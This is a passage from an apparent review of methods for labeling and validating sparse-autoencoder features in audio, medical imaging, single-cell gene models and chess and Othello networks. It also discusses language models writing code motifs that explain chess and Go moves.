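| Mixed | Both | 0.558 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The layer-20 scores are averages over 668 features of each kind. Some speech labels scored much higher, including the label for the sound /k/ and one for the spoken sequence "ing", which both scored 1.00. An explainer that is given the audio clip can therefore sometimes name a phoneme that a captioning model would miss. The two studies used different networks, though, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the clips.

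The table does not prove that text features have clearer patterns than speech features. The text evidence marks the exact token, but the speech evidence is a one-second clip in which the token lasts only a twenty-fifth of a second. The prompt places the relevant moment near the middle of the clip, but Gemini still has to pick it out from the surrounding sounds. An intruder test on the same clips would show whether it can. For mixed features, one sentence must also cover both text and sound, and Koriagin and colleagues suspect that many of these features respond to several unrelated things.

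The scores may also be too high, because the same model writes and judges the labels, and the test leaves out weak activations and deliberately chosen hard negatives.

Steering provides separate evidence for a few labels. Increasing a feature labeled as laughter raised a classifier's estimate of the probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791. Changing a speech-rate feature in one direction lengthened the voiced part of the speech from 3.96 to 10.57 seconds, and changing it in the other direction shortened it to 2.75 seconds. These features affect the output as their labels suggest. But Koriagin and colleagues chose candidate features partly by steering them and measuring the result, so these examples do not show how often a label predicts a feature's effect.

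### Scans that the explainer knows only from reports

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to data from patients who had an abdominal CT scan. They trained an SAE on each of three networks, one for the scans, one for the text of the radiologists' reports and one for laboratory results. The SAEs produced 4,285 features. The researchers labeled only the 397 that predicted at least one later disease in their main group of patients, from Stanford.

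Each feature's label is based on 20 patients drawn at random from the top quarter of its positive activations and 20 for whom it is inactive or nearly inactive. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the patients' reports, laboratory results or both, depending on the feature. It is instructed to find one or two unusual findings shared by more than 80% of the active group and to avoid statements such as "no evidence of bowel obstruction", which fit nearly everyone. Gemini reasons step by step and then writes a one-sentence label.

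To score the label, a language model reads it and the records of 40 new patients in random order. The model must sort the patients into 20 who fit the label and 20 who do not. A label passes if at least 30 of the 40 are in the right group. Random sorting would reach 30 only about once in 500 tries, so almost none of the passes are due to luck.

The labels passed on held-out Stanford patients for 88.6% of the features from the reports. Holland and colleagues then ran the same networks and SAEs, without retraining, on patients from other hospitals and tested the original labels on them. The labels passed for 76.6% of the report features at a community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic, in another state, so they do not depend entirely on how Stanford's radiologists write.

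Only 52.5% of the scan features had labels that passed. Gemini received radiologists' reports on the scans, not the scans themselves, so neither the explainer nor the judge could see a finding that radiologists seldom mention. The network's training may have raised even this pass rate, because it paired scans with reports and diagnosis codes and so encouraged the network to represent what radiologists write down.

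A feature can follow a clear pattern even when the language model fails to label it. Gemini could not find a passing label for feature I76 in the reports, but radiologists who looked at the scans that activate it saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The feature also predicts later sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and earlier research had linked blocked bowels to infections of this kind.

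Feature I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases in the study, more than any other feature. Looking at the scans was not enough to label it, so the researchers covered small cubes of the scans of 15 patients and measured how far the feature's activation fell. It fell most when they covered the spleen, the liver, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. The feature is more active in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that does not explain its associations with disease. Its most specific label is still "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", where "hepatobiliary" refers to the liver and bile ducts.

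Nearly half of the scan features failed the test. Holland and colleagues take this to mean that the reports do not consistently document these features, and I76 is good evidence of this in one case. Other features may have failed because they combine several findings, a problem the paper also reports.

A label can pass the test and still name the wrong finding. Suppose a feature responds to cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, but its label is "fluid in the abdomen", a common result of cirrhosis. If 17 of the 20 active patients and 3 of the 20 inactive ones have this fluid, the judge sorts 34 of the 40 correctly and the label passes with 85%. A better test would include patients who have either cirrhosis or fluid but not both. Holland and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, using clinically similar patients who do not activate the feature.

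Even a correct label may reveal little about the course of a disease. A scan feature for fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 later diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for related features and for basic facts about the patients, such as age, sex and smoking, only 14 of these associations remained. The feature had ten associations with liver disease, and only one remained after an adjustment that included cirrhosis. Cirrhosis can cause both the fluid and liver cancer, so the fluid may predict the cancer without contributing to it, and the label would be correct either way.

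### Gene labels from a database search

Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. Both treat each gene in a cell as a token. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity level. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both networks and found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

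A program, not a language model, labeled the features. For each feature, it took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with lists of related genes in five biological databases. If a list shared more genes with these 20 than chance would explain, the program used the list's name as an annotation. At least one annotation was found for 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features. For example, one Geneformer feature has CDK1 and CDC20 among its top genes, and its annotation is a late stage of the cell cycle.

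A statistically significant match can still be a poor description. Suppose a network covers 10,000 genes and a database lists 100 of them under one process. Twenty random genes would include 0.2 of these on average, and the probability of finding five or more is about one in a million. But if exactly five of a feature's top 20 genes are on the list, the other 15 are not part of the process. The annotated Geneformer features matched about eight lists each on average, and the search does not show which list describes a feature best.

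The names of the lists can also mislead. One Geneformer feature has the annotation "B cell activation", but the SAE was trained on K562 cells, a line of leukemia cells that are not B cells. The genes probably have another role in K562 cells, and the annotation names a process in which researchers had already studied them.

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, argue that such searches limit labels to what databases already contain. They also wanted to separate the genes that drive a feature from genes that merely tend to be active in the same cells. They take a cell **x** that activates feature *i* and find a similar cell that does not. They then replace one gene's activity at a time with its value in the second cell. The score of gene *g* is the drop in activation,

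$$a_g = f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^{(g)})$$

where **x**⁽ᵍ⁾ is the first cell with only gene *g* replaced. They average the scores over ten strongly activating cells, with three similar cells for each.

An immunologist then labeled 20 features from each of two networks, scGPT and scVI, using the highest-scoring genes. The labels included "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a type of immune cell, and the secretion of chemokines, molecules that attract immune cells. Claye and colleagues also ran a database search on the ranked genes. Nearly half of the features got no label from either the expert or the search. The swaps show which genes the network responds to, but not how those genes affect each other in the cell. They can also miss a gene if another gene is enough to keep the feature active.

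### Genes that are active together

Suppose gene C switches on genes A and B, while A has no effect on B. This invented table shows their activity in three kinds of cell.

| Cell | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| C on | high | high |
| C off | low | low |
| C on, A suppressed by researchers | low | high |

In the first two kinds of cell, A and B always match. A network trained only on such cells can predict B from A perfectly, and it may develop a feature that is active on both. The label "genes A and B, which are active together" is then correct, and a database search may add the name of a process that involves both. Only the third kind of cell shows that A does not control B. Geneformer and scGPT learn by predicting genes from other genes in ordinary cells, so their training does little to make them distinguish a gene that controls another from one that is only active alongside it.

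Removing a feature can show that a network uses it, but the feature could still reflect nothing more than genes that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features, one at a time, from a middle layer of Geneformer. The median feature affected the network's output for genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as for other genes. This is evidence that the network uses these features, although part of the effect is built into the test, because removing a feature has no direct effect on genes where it was inactive. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, but that test replaced every gene's true activity with the same value, so the result is weak evidence.

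To test whether Geneformer's features capture which genes control which others, Kendiukhov used cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 that encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Suppressing the gene significantly changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100. But for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) did the changed features match the genes that the factor is known to control. The features respond to changes in the cell's state, but they seldom group a factor's targets together.

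Kendiukhov then trained new SAEs on activity from a wider range of tissues, in case the first cells had been too uniform. The count rose from three to five of 48, but the five included none of the original three, which looks more like random variation than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the SAEs.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test could miss some knowledge of gene regulation. It used 20 cells for each suppressed gene, and suppressing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average. With 20 top genes per feature, the search for a transcription factor's targets covered at most about 50 genes on average. The database of known targets is also incomplete.

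A match would not have proved that Geneformer represents which genes control others, either. The researchers measured the cells after suppressing the gene, so the network's input already included any resulting change in its targets. A feature for those targets could respond to that change without any information about its cause. A more direct test would start with an ordinary cell, lower the transcription factor's activity in the input and leave every other gene as it was. If the network then predicted the changes seen in real cells, it would have to represent more than which genes are active together.

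## Chess networks: labels written as rules that a program can check

In board games, a program that implements the rules can check whether a label such as "a knight attacks this square" is true. This avoids the problems of many earlier tests, which depended on incomplete databases or on judges that could misread the evidence. The check takes very little compute, so researchers can calculate precision and recall over millions of positions instead of a sample of 40. They can also move a single piece and repeat the test.

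The label has to be exact enough to write as a program, like "king in check" rather than "pressure on the kingside". The program tests only whether the label is true of a position, so the feature may still respond to something else that is present whenever the label is true.

### Scoring features against known properties

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares SAEs using two small language models trained on lists of moves from board games. ChessGPT was trained on 16 million human chess games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". OthelloGPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. Neither model receives the board, so each has to infer the position from the moves. ChessGPT's predicted move is legal 99.8% of the time.

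The researchers wrote each property of the board as a function that returns 1 or 0. For chess, 768 functions test whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square, and others test for tactics. They then measured how well an SAE covers a set of properties *G*:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(i, t, g)$$

Here *F*₁(*i*, *t*, *g*) is the F1 of feature *i* as a detector of property *g*, where the feature counts as active if its activation is above a fraction *t* of its maximum. For each property, the formula uses the feature and threshold that give the highest F1. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model. The table gives the best F1 for six chess properties. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the correct answers to detect a property from the network's activity.

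| Property | Linear probe | Best SAE feature | Best SAE feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fork (one piece attacks two) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin (a piece shields its king) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

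The queen feature's F1 of 0.96 is weak evidence that the network learned to represent the queen, because an SAE trained on a network with random weights reaches 0.93 (last column). Most players keep their queen until late in the game, so a feature that tracks the move number does almost as well. For "can give check", even a feature that is always active may score well. If a property holds in a share *p* of positions, such a feature has a precision of *p*, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.52 when *p* is 0.35. The scores for check and *en passant* are much stronger evidence. The low scores for forks and pins may be partly due to ChessGPT itself, because the probe also did poorly on them.

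Coverage starts from a list of properties, so it can find only what the researchers thought to include. Two other studies started from the features. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Poupart used a clustering program to arrange the features into a tree by how similarly they activate, and chose not to have a language model explain them because that would add another "black box layer". The tree shows which features behave alike but does not label them. Poupart interpreted a few hand-picked features by eye, including one that seemed to respond to threats by rooks.

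*Chessformer* (2026) presents a less selective sample from Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. It shows annotated positions for the first 20 features, in arbitrary order, from each of two layers. Many features in the network correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. Others were hard to interpret from whole positions but became clear once the researchers saw which squares activated them.

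### Labels for Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined labels written from examples with rule-based tests. They studied BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every activation belongs to a square.

The features come from two relatives of the SAE. A transcoder uses a few active features to approximate the output of a feedforward layer from the layer's input. A Lorsa does the same for an attention layer, which moves information between squares, and each of its features also shows which squares its activation came from. BT4 has 15 layers of each kind, and each layer's transcoder or Lorsa has 16,384 features, for a total of 491,520.

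People wrote the labels after looking at the squares that most activated each feature. Lin and colleagues report that language models still struggle to interpret these features reliably, even when given the position, the active squares and, for a Lorsa feature, the squares that contributed to it.

Three chess players, with ratings from about 1000 (a beginner) to over 2100 (a strong club player), scored how consistent each feature's activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. For a fair comparison, the players scored Lorsa features without seeing the contributing squares, which may have lowered that average. The scores are evidence that the features have patterns a player can recognize, but they don't measure whether anyone has stated those patterns correctly.

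The researchers wrote a rule by hand for each of 21 features and measured its precision and recall. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation was above 10% of its maximum. The table gives nine results, with F1 calculated from the published figures. "Own" refers to the player to move.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
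| Own pawn | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| Target square of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| Square where own queen or rook gives checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| Skewer that costs own rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |
| Square of the same color as own king | 100% | 8.6% | 0.16 |
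| Source square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

The labels for single pieces are perfect. In the skewer, the opponent checks the king and captures the rook or queen behind it once the king moves away. Out of every 1,000 squares that fit this rule, the feature is active on 116, and it is also active on about 46 squares that do not fit. The source-square feature, which marks the piece about to move, has the lowest F1:

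$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.880 \times 0.017}{0.880 + 0.017} \approx 0.033$$

Lin and colleagues chose the 21 features, fewer than one in 20,000, because they were interpretable, so the table does not show how well people could label a typical feature.

Some rules also differ from the labels they are supposed to test. The rule for the checkmate feature requires only a check by the queen or rook. Because every checkmate is a check but few checks are checkmates, the precision of the label as written cannot exceed 64.5% and may be much lower. Another label concerns squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank (a row of the board), but the printed rule names a knight, probably by mistake, since knights don't move along ranks. Lin and colleagues say they kept their rule language concise instead of fully formal, which makes such mismatches easy to miss.

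Experiments on one position support two of the labels more directly. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture a higher one. When the researchers took White's pawn off g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board and removing the "own pawn" feature on g2 instead had nearly the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%.

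The other experiment used the feature for squares that an enemy rook defends, which in this position is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, reduced the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%. The feature's recall is only 23.8%, so a feature can miss most of the cases that fit its label and still affect the network's choice in the way the label suggests.

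### Why a feature can miss most of its cases

Recall may be low because the feature covers only part of the concept and other features cover the rest, or because the label is too broad and leaves out a condition. Lin and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which training divides a concept among several features, or absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in some cases and the general one does not.

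The two explanations need different tests, and both can be true of the same feature. If the feature is a fragment, combining it with other features that have the same label should raise recall. If the label is missing a condition, some further property should separate the cases where the feature is active from those it misses.

The source-square feature is almost certainly only part of how BT4 represents the source square. The feature comes from the last layer, and BT4 scores each move by combining the activity on the move's source and target squares. BT4 therefore needs information about the source square in every position, but this feature marks it in only 1.7% of positions.

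But the label may also be too broad. Suppose the researchers test 10,000 positions, each with one source square, and the feature is active on 170 of those source squares and on 23 other squares. If 200 of the preferred moves are rook checks, and these include all 170 correct activations, then the narrower label "source square of a rook check" has a recall of 85%, the same 88% precision as the broad label, and an F1 of 0.87. If the 170 moves have nothing in common except being preferred, no narrower label can improve the score in this way. A program could try hundreds of such conditions, but the paper reports only the broad label.

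The label for the feature on squares of the king's color more clearly lacks a condition. In the paper's example, the feature is active on every square of that color, but its recall over many positions is only 8.6%, so it must be inactive in most of them. The label omits what distinguishes the positions where it is active. The feature might depend on which bishops remain, since a bishop always stays on squares of one color. Its perfect precision is also less impressive because half the squares on the board have the king's color, so random activations would reach 50%.

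Karvonen and colleagues found that both explanations apply in ChessGPT. Some features respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature has perfect precision for "white pawn on e4" but misses every position where the pawn is on e4 and the knight is elsewhere. The researchers also reconstructed the board from all the features that had at least 95% precision for some property. Together, these features captured much more of the board than single features did, with an F1 of 0.85 compared with an average of 0.48 for the best single feature for each piece and square. An appendix gives these figures as 0.67 and 0.41.

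Combining features can lower precision, as Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their agent sorts colored shapes into four buckets according to a rule it has to discover. For each shape and each bucket, they grouped all the features that had a precision of at least 80% for choosing it. At least one feature in the group was active on 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and on every decision involving a given bucket. But the false positives of the individual features add up, so the groups had a precision of 72.2% for shapes and 51.3% for buckets.

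Features with the same label may overlap instead of dividing a concept between them. Two of Leela's Lorsa features are labeled as the movement of the player's own bishop, with recalls of 65.8% and 85.8%. If both recalls were measured on the same set of squares, the two features must be active together on at least half of those squares. They look more like copies in different layers than parts of one concept.

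Lin and colleagues treat the high precision of their tactical features as evidence that the labels are valid. The precision does show that the labels are related to what the features detect, but a label with a recall of 11.6% or 1.7% is a poor guide to when a feature will be active, whatever explains the low recall.

### Check features that need a plus sign

In a five-day project on ChessGPT, Kutasov and Steinberg looked more closely at features for check. They chose 30 features of one SAE that counted as perfect classifiers of check by Karvonen and colleagues' measures. Many were active only when the player to move was in check, but were inactive during many other checks.

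The label "check" was too broad for these features, and the SAE had split the concept among many of them. Kutasov and Steinberg wrote a narrower rule for each feature. A program recorded simple facts about every position that strongly activated the feature, such as which piece attacked the king and from which direction. Any fact that held in most of those positions became part of the rule. If the attacker was always a bishop but the direction varied, the rule was "check by a bishop". They judged the rules fairly successful, although nearly all had unexplained exceptions.

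Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, because the moves alone determine whether the king is in check. When the text stopped just before a plus sign, ChessGPT predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so it can predict check from the moves. But when Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign and let the text continue, the 30 features almost never became active, even though the position was the same.

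In ordinary games, "the king is in check" and "the last move ended with a plus sign" are true at exactly the same times. A program would therefore measure the same precision and recall for both rules, however many positions it checked. Only the edited text separates them, much as adding a bow tie to a dog separated "tie" from "chin". The features may still detect more than the plus sign, because in every game ChessGPT learned from, a missing plus sign meant no check, so the edited text contains conflicting evidence.

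Without the sign, the model's probability of choosing a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg expected a larger drop if the model had lost all information about the check, since most moves are illegal when the king is under attack. Some of that information must therefore be outside the 30 features. Activating the features artificially made the model more likely to write "K", the letter that begins a king move, so the model uses them roughly as the label suggests.

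### Labels as code

In a reply to Kutasov and Steinberg, a reader proposed a way to automate the labelling. A language model that accepts images would look at the positions that activate a feature most and write the feature's label as a function, using existing code to test conditions such as whether a king is in check. The function would mark the matching positions in a large set, and a linear probe would learn to detect them from the network's activity. The language model would then revise the function using the positions on which the probe and the feature disagreed. The reader expected the labels to be either very long or low in recall.

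Kutasov and Steinberg liked the idea but warned about the choice of examples. If the language model saw the active positions and an equal number of random inactive ones, "is in check" would look like an excellent label. This is why the label scored well in the chess example in the first section. If the label is written as code, a program can check for this problem by searching a whole database for positions that fit the label but leave the feature inactive.

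As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had a language model write labels as code for the features of a game-playing network and then scored those labels with a program, though existing work covers parts of this proposal.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used a standard algorithm to write the rules. The algorithm builds a decision tree, which predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The paths through the tree that end in high activations become a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes a move to C0 legal. The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

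Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one way of making a move legal, then compared positions where the move was legal for that reason with positions where it was legal for another. Excluding squares near the center, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The effect is specific to the rule, but the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

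In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) applied decision trees to transcoder features in a network for a smaller Othello board. The trees could use about 700 properties and apply up to ten tests in a row. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, but in the last layer only 1.8% did. Some of the simplest rules did not describe the board. For example, one SAE feature was active until a player moved on a particular square, a pattern that a list of tactical properties would have missed.

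Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive positions, so these scores are probably too high. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of positions, and its rule holds in all of those and in 1% of the others. The rule's F1 is 0.995 on a balanced sample but 0.67 over all positions.

In the last layer, about 71% of the features had a rule with an F1 above 0.90, but Zhang describes most of these rules as too complex for people to understand. A program can check a rule with ten conditions as easily as a rule with one, so a rule can score well without helping a reader understand the feature. For another 13 to 20% of features, the 700 properties were not enough to write an adequate rule.

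A language model might do better than a decision tree here, because it could define a new property instead of choosing from a fixed list. The closest evidence comes from work on text. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) labeled features of language models with expressions in a small formal language instead of plain language. These labels were as accurate as plain-language ones, and shorter and more consistent.

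## Language models' explanations of chess and Go moves, tested on new positions

Here, language models explain an engine's moves rather than label single features. A chess engine chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the resulting positions. The language model is given only boards, whereas the people who labeled features inside Leela used the network's activations. The task still resembles feature labeling, because the model compares positions that share a property with positions that lack it and has to name the difference. The shared property is an advantage for one player. An engine can measure this advantage in any new position, so the results show how well language models find the right concept in a game when a program can check the answer.

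### Eight boards to learn from and 24 for the test

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight language models write explanations of moves as code. A reader of Kutasov and Steinberg's project had proposed something similar for feature labels. Press and Golubev's test has five steps.

1. **Find a choice between two moves.** They take 100 positions from master-level games in which one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it. The engine Stockfish must value the best move at 0.75 to 1.25 pawns in the player's favor, which corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61%. It must value the weaker move at no more than half a pawn.
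2. **Continue the game.** Stockfish plays on from both moves in several plausible ways. Positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are positives, and positions that follow the weaker move are negatives. All are quiet, with no king in check and no obvious way to win material at once.
3. **Make nearby negatives.** These also follow the best move, but the player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. Each one differs from a position that keeps the advantage only in the last move by each side.
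4. **Write a motif.** The language model sees four positives and four negatives. It writes a motif, which is a yes-or-no property of a position, as a Python function that should return True on the positives and False on the negatives.
5. **Test it.** The function runs on 24 new positions: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. The model never sees a nearby negative before the test.

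The score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

$$\text{score} = \min(A_{\text{positive}},\ A_{\text{negative}},\ A_{\text{nearby}})$$

In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives. It is also true of a nearby negative, where the pawn is still on d6 but the advantage has gone. The pawn happens to remain there in one set of continuations and not in the other. If this pattern held across all 24 test positions, the motif would be right on 16 of them (67%) but score zero. Without the nearby negatives, which are a kind of hard negative, it would score 100%.

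When Press and Golubev simply asked the models for motifs, average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. Many motifs were as superficial as the pawn on d6. One from Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook, and one from Claude Fable 5 required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. Each was true of the eight boards its model had seen, but also of every nearby negative, so both scored zero. A few motifs were much better. One from GPT-5.5, that an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king, scored 0.875.

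These failures are partly due to the evidence, because dozens of simple rules can separate four boards from four others, and those boards don't show which rule will still hold after a small change to a position. A strong player would use general knowledge of chess to reject a rule based on the position of a single pawn. The models often did not, even though the prompt asked for general chess concepts.

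### The BinProp search

BinProp, the method that Press and Golubev propose, builds a library of motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from games by strong players. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns according to Stockfish, and in the other half the player is behind by the same amount. The language model proposes one motif at a time, and a program measures how much more often the motif holds in winning positions (*W*) than in losing ones (*L*):

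$$\Delta(f) = P(f = 1 \mid W) - P(f = 1 \mid L)$$

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp rejects a motif if its Δ is one point or less. It also rejects a motif if more than 70% of the winning positions where it holds also satisfy an existing motif, unless the new motif has the higher Δ, in which case it replaces the existing one. After each rejection, the model receives the reason, often with positions on which its function went wrong. The loop runs for 100 proposals.

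To explain a move, BinProp checks how well each motif in the library fits the eight boards. A motif's fit is its accuracy on the four positives or on the four negatives, whichever is lower. BinProp multiplies the fit by Δ and picks the three motifs with the highest products. The table gives the average scores on the 100 test positions.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain (95% interval) |
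|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.072 (0.040 to 0.103) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.144 (0.105 to 0.184) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.042 (−0.004 to 0.088) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.136 (0.089 to 0.186) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.182 (0.147 to 0.218) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.169 (0.132 to 0.206) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.242 (0.210 to 0.275) |
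| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.265 (0.220 to 0.311) |

BinProp improved the average for every model, though the interval for DeepSeek includes zero. Fable 5 had the lowest score without the library and the highest with it, so a poor result from direct prompting does not mean a model lacks the relevant chess concepts.

It is less clear whether showing the model feedback and its earlier motifs improves the search. In shorter runs of up to 32 proposals, Press and Golubev compared the full loop with independent proposals, which the model made without seeing either. With about the same number of tokens, independent proposals did better for Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and worse for GLM-5.2, but these were single runs. In a second comparison, with three runs per model, the full loop did better for three of the four models. The check against the eight boards matters much more. When BinProp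 chose motifs by Δ alone, without requiring them to fit the boards, Qwen's score fell from 0.178 to 0.016. Among motifs that passed the check, choosing at random worked about as well as BinProp's ranking.

### What the score can show

The scores look low partly because each one is the lowest of three results. Consider a function that in effect tosses a coin for every board. It is right half the time in each group of eight, but the expected value of its lowest accuracy is

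$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} P(X \ge k)^3 \approx 0.35$$

where *X* is the number of heads in eight tosses. Every chess average in the table is below this. The motifs are not necessarily worse than coin tosses as chess knowledge, because real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards. A motif that is true of the positives is often true of all the nearby negatives too, and then it scores zero. But a motif whose answers vary from board to board can score higher than one whose answers are uniform, even if neither has anything to do with the advantage. A control with arbitrary functions would show how much of BinProp's gain comes from this.

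The same problem affects an estimate of how much the selection could improve. Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best motif for each position from those that all eight models had selected with BinProp. This raised the score to 0.660, which they take as a sign that better selection could help. However, picking the best of 24 functions that guess by coin toss in the same way would give about 0.60.

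Another experiment provides better evidence that the score reflects chess knowledge. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten BinProp motifs and used each set to build a simple evaluator, which adds up the weights of the motifs that hold. They checked how often each evaluator agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

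A high score still does not guarantee a good explanation. All the positives have a Stockfish value of at least 0.75 pawns, and all the negatives of both kinds have at most 0.5. The rule "Stockfish values this position at more than 0.6 pawns" would therefore score 1.00 without explaining anything. BinProp's rules forbid calling an engine, but a function that combines many signs of a good position could approximate one. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. One of these motifs holds if the player's own pieces are safe and there is any of several kinds of target, such as a profitable capture, a weak pawn under attack or pressure on the enemy king. Opus 5 scored almost as high with simpler motifs, 20 of which, out of 30, were about a single concept, so this complexity does not seem necessary.

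Press and Golubev also acknowledge that the score measures only how well a motif separates favorable from unfavorable positions, not whether it matches how the engine evaluates moves. Stockfish may rate a move highly for reasons unrelated to the motif, just as a network may not use a feature in the way its label suggests.

### Explanations with other purposes

Press and Golubev applied their test to two earlier methods. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to detect concepts such as king safety in Leela's internal activity, then had a language model comment on a move using the concepts it affected most. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) gave a language model a small tree of engine moves and had it write a plan for meeting the opponent's replies. With Fable 5 as the language model,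 the first method scored 0.051 and the second 0.024.

Both methods produce prose, which Fable 5 had to translate into functions for the test, and some of the meaning may have been lost. The plans are also meant to help someone play, so Cui and colleagues judge them by the player's winning chances at the end of a chess puzzle. When OpenAI's o3 model was the player, plans it had written from the engine's moves raised the average from 0.622 to 0.813, while descriptions written from the names of the relevant concepts raised it only to 0.648. In a separate set of puzzles, 30 students improved from 0.437 to 0.513 with o3's plans and to 0.531 with explanations from a chess manual. A text can therefore help someone find good moves without naming a property that applies to other positions, and the name of a correct concept may be little help in choosing a move.

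### Go and other games

Press and Golubev ran the same search on Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. The engine KataGo replaced Stockfish, and the difference between winning and losing positions was measured in points of territory. Direct prompting scored between 0.051 and 0.245, and BinProp scored between 0.149 and 0.314. All eight models scored higher with BinProp. The motifs from direct prompting again depended on fixed places, such as three black stones on one particular part of the board. BinProp's motifs estimated territory from nearby stones or compared how many stones each side had in danger of capture.

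In shogi (Japanese chess), all eight models also did better with a library of general motifs than with motifs written for the position. In draughts, seven did better with the library, but Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested a single Go concept, atari, with a change as small as those in the nearby negatives. A move gives atari if it leaves a group of enemy stones with only one empty neighboring point, so that the next move can capture the group. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that a certain move gives atari in only one position of each pair. They tested LoGos, a Go language model with 7 billion parameters, after further training on Go terms and commentary.

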